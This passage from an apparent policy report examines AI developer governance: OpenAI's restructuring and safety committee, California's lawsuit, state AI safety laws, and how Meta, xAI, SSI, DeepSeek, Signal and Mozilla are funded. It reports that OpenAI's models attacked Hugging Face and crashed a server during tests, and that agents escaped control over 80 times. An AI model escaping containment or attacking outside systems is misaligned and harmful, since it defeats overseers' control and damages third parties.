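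| Can the states oversee the business? | Yes, through the nonprofit | Hardly at all | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the new agreements |
| Does the nonprofit govern artificial general intelligence? | Yes | No | No |

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI made 20 concessions to the two states. These matter most for safety:

- The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
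- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The chair can attend the company's board meetings and gets the same information as its directors.
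- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its right to appoint directors.

The second item, OpenAI's safety clause, replaces the usual balancing of interests in a public benefit corporation (PBC). Suppose delaying a release would cost shareholders $2 billion and slightly reduce a serious danger. Directors of an ordinary PBC may weigh the loss against the danger, but OpenAI's directors must ignore the loss. They could still justify a hasty release that investors want by arguing that the money would pay for safety research, or that waiting would hand the lead to a less careful rival, because those are claims about the mission.

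OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security." The campaigners regret that the clause doesn't explicitly cover lobbying. The clause also does little for openness. If directors wanted to publish a model's weights and investors objected, the directors would have to balance the competing interests as usual, unless publication raised a safety issue.

Investors' only recourse against directors they dislike is to remove them, which takes a two-thirds shareholder vote and is limited to a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation owns about 26% of the shares, so if it opposed a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for it. If new share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, that figure would fall to 78%. In either case the Foundation would choose the replacements.

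The states have a right to notice but no veto. If the Foundation planned to give up its right to appoint directors, Bonta, the California Attorney General, would have three weeks to study the plan and could hire experts at the Foundation's expense. He would probably have to go to court to stop it. Under his agreement, disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The campaigners think the states could also intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, but nobody has tried this.

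### Has the committee stopped a release?

In November 2025 Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, said it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met." He declined to say whether it had ever done so, citing confidentiality, according to Fortune (2025).

Six months later he had to testify under oath at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to a September report by the same campaigners, Not For Private Gain (2026), he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He also said nobody had objected.

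This is the best evidence that a body that investors don't appoint has slowed OpenAI's releases. But Kolter's published testimony doesn't reveal which models were delayed or for how long, and the committee may have made one or both requests before the restructuring. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays were too short to cost much.

OpenAI also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, so the delay isn't evidence that the committee used its power. OpenAI did, however, accept the delay while it was planning a stock-market listing.

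OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during internal tests, so the power to halt a release could not have prevented the attack. The committee also oversees safety in development, so it could have demanded better containment if it had known about the problem. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of the tests but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the models crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about these earlier signs.

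### Directors with two jobs

The states had given OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only the Foundation. In September, with about a month left, OpenAI had not named one, and Kolter was still the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. OpenAI had added two directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but each joined both boards. Each also runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

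This overlap weakens the safety clause, because the same people may have to consider shareholders' returns when they set prices but ignore those returns when they discuss a release. OpenAI must train these directors every year in their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide the training.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about the two delays is some evidence against that. But his committee consists of part-time directors, and the campaigners found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described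 the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization." He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to deny the Foundation's oversight role.

The states also have few people to do this work. California's complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Attorney General Bonta, while OpenAI has thousands of employees. The OpenAI Foundation must pay for experts when Bonta reviews a change of control or a similar transaction, but not when he wants experts to examine how OpenAI tests a model. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and neither side publishes what they discuss.

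### California goes to court

In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups cited evidence from the Musk trial when it asked Bonta to revisit his deal with OpenAI, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

Bonta's public action came after the Hugging Face attack. He opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November he sued the Foundation and the company. Jennings warned in 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom," but Delaware does not appear to have sued.

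In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments with constant oversight, then ignored or missed signs that models had escaped. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mainly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

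If the last accusation is right, the regular meetings that California negotiated in 2025 have not given the state a clear view of OpenAI's testing. Bonta had to subpoena the details and says he still hasn't received them.

The complaint cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law. Bonta could use either against a developer with no charity in its structure, such as Google. The unfair competition law can let the state enforce a voluntary safety promise, because a company that advertises safeguards it doesn't use may be deceiving its customers. Such enforcement may also lead developers to promise less.

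Bonta blames a culture that put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Investors may have encouraged that culture, but Bonta doesn't need to prove why OpenAI acted as it did, only that it misled people or endangered the public.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding promises himself. He claimed that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. He wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and award damages to OpenAI's charitable arm.

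After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, OPB reported. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on May 18, 2026 and dismissed the claims. The court therefore never had to decide whether OpenAI had made the promises Musk described or broken them. Those questions will stay open unless a higher court revives the case.

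A deadline for suing is a particular problem when a company changes gradually. OpenAI's commitments to investors grew in steps from 2019 on, and a donor might reasonably tolerate each step, then find it is too late to object. Few donors could afford such a case anyway, and Musk's motives were open to attack because he owned a competing AI company.

Even so, the lawsuit brought out evidence that had not emerged through public oversight. Kolter disclosed the two delays because a lawyer questioned him in court, and much of what the public knows about Altman's 2023 dismissal comes from the same trial.

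### Laws that apply whoever owns the developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers large developers of the most advanced models whether or not they have outside investors. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. Suppose an investor wants a company to test its next model for two weeks instead of two months. If the framework promises two months, the shorter test would break the law. If it promises only "appropriate testing," the investor can probably get its way.

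OpenAI has already shown how a developer can limit its exposure. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and European rules, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework as a separate policy. The campaigners call the new document watered-down. In the older one, OpenAI committed to stop developing a model that reached certain critical abilities and to work with outside testers. The newer one omits the first commitment, and under it OpenAI "may" seek outside input. It also applies mainly to models OpenAI releases, not those it uses internally. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 for breaking the newer, weaker framework. Some critics claim it violated California's AI safety laws when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

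The reporting duty also has gaps. Under SB 53 as California enacted it in 2025, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Many of the 80 losses of control that Bonta describes might not qualify.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Employees who work on serious risks may report a substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company, and the developer may not retaliate against them. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. If one of these employees learned that an investor had pushed through a dangerous release, they could alert the state under these protections, which don't cover telling a journalist.

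New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. At its third-quarter 2026 pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so the publicity is likely to hurt a large developer more than the fine.

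Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time and adds an annual independent audit, which the other two lack. Large developers must undergo the audit from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test even if no employee came forward, but the audit may come months after the release.

These laws mostly make a developer's decisions public rather than prevent them. A developer doesn't need California's permission to release a model, and it can lawfully prioritize speed for its investors' sake if it publishes the required documents and follows them. Disclosure may still change its decisions, because customers, insurers and people harmed by a model can use the information.

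The federal government has relied on persuasion. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 because of its advanced abilities (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). President Trump had ordered agencies that month to set up a testing program that was voluntary for developers. Congress could also override the state laws, as it considered doing in late 2025. California Attorney General Bonta joined a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general in opposing the idea (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)).

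## Does it help to have no outside investors, or investors without votes?

A founder can make it hard for investors to overrule the developer by selling them shares with few votes, paying for the work without them, or setting up a charity. But the founder can still change their mind about safety or openness, and the developer still needs money for computers. State safety laws apply to the developer whoever owns it.

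### How super-voting shares work

Super-voting shares carry more votes than the shares a company sells to the public. At Meta, Class A shares have one vote each and Class B shares have ten. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, holds nearly all of Class B.

A founder whose shares carry ten votes each needs only a little over one eleventh of the shares to outvote everyone else. In a company with 1,100 shares, 101 Class B shares carry 1,010 votes, and the other 999 shares carry 999. At Meta, Class B made up 16% of the shares represented at the annual meeting in May 2026 and had 66% of the votes, according to figures from Boardroom Alpha.

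At that meeting, a proposal to give every share one vote received 26.5% support. Without Zuckerberg's votes it would have received 85.2%, according to the newsletter article *Meta AGM Results*. One director, John Elkann, kept his seat although most votes other than Zuckerberg's went against him. In Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the board argues that the share structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term.

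Without Zuckerberg's votes, the proposals closest to safety would still have failed. One on data protection and AI chatbots would have received 21.3%, and one on child safety and executive pay 11.1%. Some shareholders may have disliked the wording or followed the board's advice. Still, these votes give little support to Hart and Zingales's hope that diversified shareholders will restrain a harmful company.

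Investors keep buying such shares. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. The voting structure may not be the reason, since founders of promising companies are the ones who can insist on keeping control.

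### Meta closes its best model, then opens it

Meta launched its Llama models in February 2023 and let outside developers download the weights. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would stay committed to open source. But a year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (SiliconANGLE (2025)).

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that Meta's shares rose 6%. Investors may have liked the decision to withhold the weights, or they may just have been relieved that Meta had a competitive model again.

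The secrecy ended in August, when Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop. That month Zuckerberg also wrote a 6,500-word essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. In October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called the most capable American open-weight model, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). Meta may have intended this all along, since Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) notes that Axios had reported in April that Meta planned new open releases.

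No outside shareholder could have forced or prevented any of these decisions, so none of them was an investor override. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to reassure investors. A founder with most of the votes still has reason to care about the share price, because much of his wealth is in the company and Meta pays its executives largely in stock.

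Competition explains the reversal better than safety does. If Meta had closed Muse Spark because the model was dangerous, the company would need to explain what had changed by October. Throughout that time, Chinese developers had been winning over people who wanted open models.

### xAI gives up its public-benefit status

Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had dropped this status by May 9, 2024. Ten weeks before that date, Musk had first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

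Hardly anyone noticed. In spring 2025 Fan and Nguyen still described xAI's corporate structure, like Anthropic's, as a response to concerns about AI safety.

Later in May 2024, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion. The new investors may have preferred an ordinary corporation, but there is no public evidence that they asked for one. Musk controlled xAI and could have made the change for his own reasons. Public-benefit status does little to constrain a founder who controls the company and wants to drop the status.

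In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI. SpaceX now has to divide its money and attention among AI, rockets and satellites, and Musk is still in charge.

### Safe Superintelligence has nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, a month after he left OpenAI. The company planned to build a safe AI far more capable than people without releasing any products first. It said this would insulate its work from short-term commercial pressure, and that its team, investors and business model all served the same goal (Fortune (2024)).

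SSI does have outside investors. It raised $1 billion in September 2024, and a few months later investors valued it at more than six times its September valuation, although it had no product and had not said how it would make money. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that even the investors had seen little of its research. In July 2026 the chip designer Nvidia invested another $5 billion.

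So far SSI has kept to its plan. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* reports that SSI has raised about $8 billion and has roughly 50 employees, but has released no model, product or paper in more than two years. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that a first product might be close, but none appeared. CNBC reported in June 2025 that Meta had tried to buy SSI and that Sutskever refused. Gross then left to join Meta.

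It is less clear what protects SSI's independence. The company has no mission guardians and has not published its investors' voting rights, so the protection may come from Sutskever's shares, the investors' patience, or both.

Nvidia now has more leverage over SSI than most investors do. SSI used to rely mainly on Google's chips. According to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), the new deal will give SSI about ten times as much computing power, on Nvidia's next generation of hardware, and Nvidia has had rare access to SSI's confidential research. Nvidia has no obvious need for SSI to launch a chatbot, since it profits when developers buy chips. But if it disliked SSI's direction, it could make SSI's next stage of research very hard to carry out.

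SSI's insulation also limits what the public can learn about its work. It has published no safety research, so outsiders can't tell whether freedom from product deadlines has led to safer AI. SSI also has nothing to sell, so it hasn't yet faced the hardest choice, which is whether to hold back a product it is tempted to sell too early.

### DeepSeek takes money but keeps the votes

The Chinese developer DeepSeek had no outside investors until 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had founded, and used to say that money had never been the problem. DeepSeek published the weights of its leading models, including V3, R1 and, in April 2026, V4.

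That same month, DeepSeek began looking for outside money. The Information reports that alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model drove the company to raise funds. DeepSeek's rising costs were also putting pressure on High-Flyer, according to a CNBC report summarized in Hedgeweek's *DeepSeek seeks new capital*.

The first round closed in June at about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), of which Liang himself contributed about 20 billion. The Decoder describes the unusual terms:

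- Outside investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, and got no votes in DeepSeek.
- They can't sell for five years.
- China's state-backed AI fund was the exception. It invested directly in DeepSeek and kept its voting rights.

Liang told the investors beforehand that he would put basic research ahead of short-term profit and planned to keep building open-source models. The terms make it hard for them to object later, because they have no votes with which to replace the management and can't sell their shares to a bidder with other plans.

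An investor could still refuse to fund the next round, which is the threat Weiss describes, but DeepSeek had more offers than it needed. In July it suspended its second round, days after comments attributed to Liang about competition between the United States and China went viral (Fan and Li (2026)). The investors came back and the round reportedly ended at about 105.5 billion yuan, more than twice the original target, while Liang kept control through his 99% stake in the firm that manages the investors' partnership, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*.

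DeepSeek has stayed open so far. In *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*, 孔 (2026) observed in October that since news of the fundraising broke, the company's official social media account had posted only about models, open source and technical reports. But DeepSeek has had the investors for only about six months, and it is reportedly preparing to list in Shanghai in 2027, although Liang had earlier said he was in no hurry to go public.

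The state may matter more than the other investors. State-owned capital reportedly supplied 27% of the second round, and the AI fund has votes from the first round. Beijing could want DeepSeek to keep publishing so that Chinese technology spreads abroad, or to stop publishing if it came to see the best models as a security risk. There is no public evidence that it has pressed for either, and it could regulate DeepSeek without owning any shares.

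### Signal and Mozilla have no shareholders

The Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messenger Signal, is a charity. WhatsApp co-founder Brian Acton lent it the money to start. By the end of 2018, the loan had grown to about $105 million, interest-free and not due until 2068, according to the foundation's tax filings. A lender on those terms has little power to demand anything, though Acton also chairs the foundation's board.

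Signal runs no ads and publishes its source code. In November 2023 it reported costs of about $14 million a year for infrastructure and $19 million for staff, and expected to need about $50 million a year by 2025. At that rate Acton's whole loan would last about two years, so Signal has to keep persuading its users to donate.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has no outside investors because the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation owns it outright. But it has come to depend on Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. In May 2025, Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified that Firefox brings in about 90% of the company's revenue and that about 85% of this comes from Google, so Google supplies roughly three quarters of Mozilla's revenue.

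Testifying in the US government's case against Google's search monopoly, Muhlheim warned that a ban on such payments could put Firefox out of business. A nonprofit that campaigns for an open internet was therefore arguing in court that Google should be allowed to keep paying it. In September 2025 the judge let the payments continue but barred exclusive deals.

Google doesn't seem to have dictated how Firefox works. Since 2019 the browser has blocked many advertising trackers by default, which an advertising company would be unlikely to want. Mozilla can also change customers as long as another one is willing to pay, as it did when it made Yahoo the default search engine for its American users in 2014 and returned to Google three years later.

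### Could any of them pay for a frontier model?

The table shows how long each organization's money would last if it had to make payments as large as Anthropic's, which are $70.7 billion a year.

| Organization | Who has the final say | Who else can apply pressure | Money | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Staff, the stock market | $83 billion operating profit in 2025 | 14 months |
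| DeepSeek | Liang | The Chinese state | about $23 billion raised in 2026 | 4 months |
| SSI | Not public | Nvidia | about $8 billion raised since 2024 | 6 weeks |
| Mozilla | Its foundation | Google | about $650 million revenue in 2023 | 3 days |
| Signal | Its foundation | Donors | about $50 million a year | 6 hours |

This comparison is harsh because Anthropic's bill also covers serving customers and building capacity for later years, while a single training run costs far less. DeepSeek released V4 before its first outside round closed, so one rich founder and a hedge fund could still pay for a leading open model in April 2026. But Liang evidently decided that they could not pay for later work without outside investors.

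Meta is the only organization in the table that could cover such a bill from its own profits. Like Google, it can subsidize its models with advertising revenue, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. A new developer has no such business to draw on. It can copy Liang's terms only if investors are eager enough to give up their votes, which is most likely when the founder has already built something valuable.

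A charity could pay for safety research or smaller models, but to build the largest models at 2026 prices it would need a donor willing to give tens of billions of dollars, or a customer like Google. OpenAI needed more money than its donors gave even when computing cost a small fraction of what it does now.
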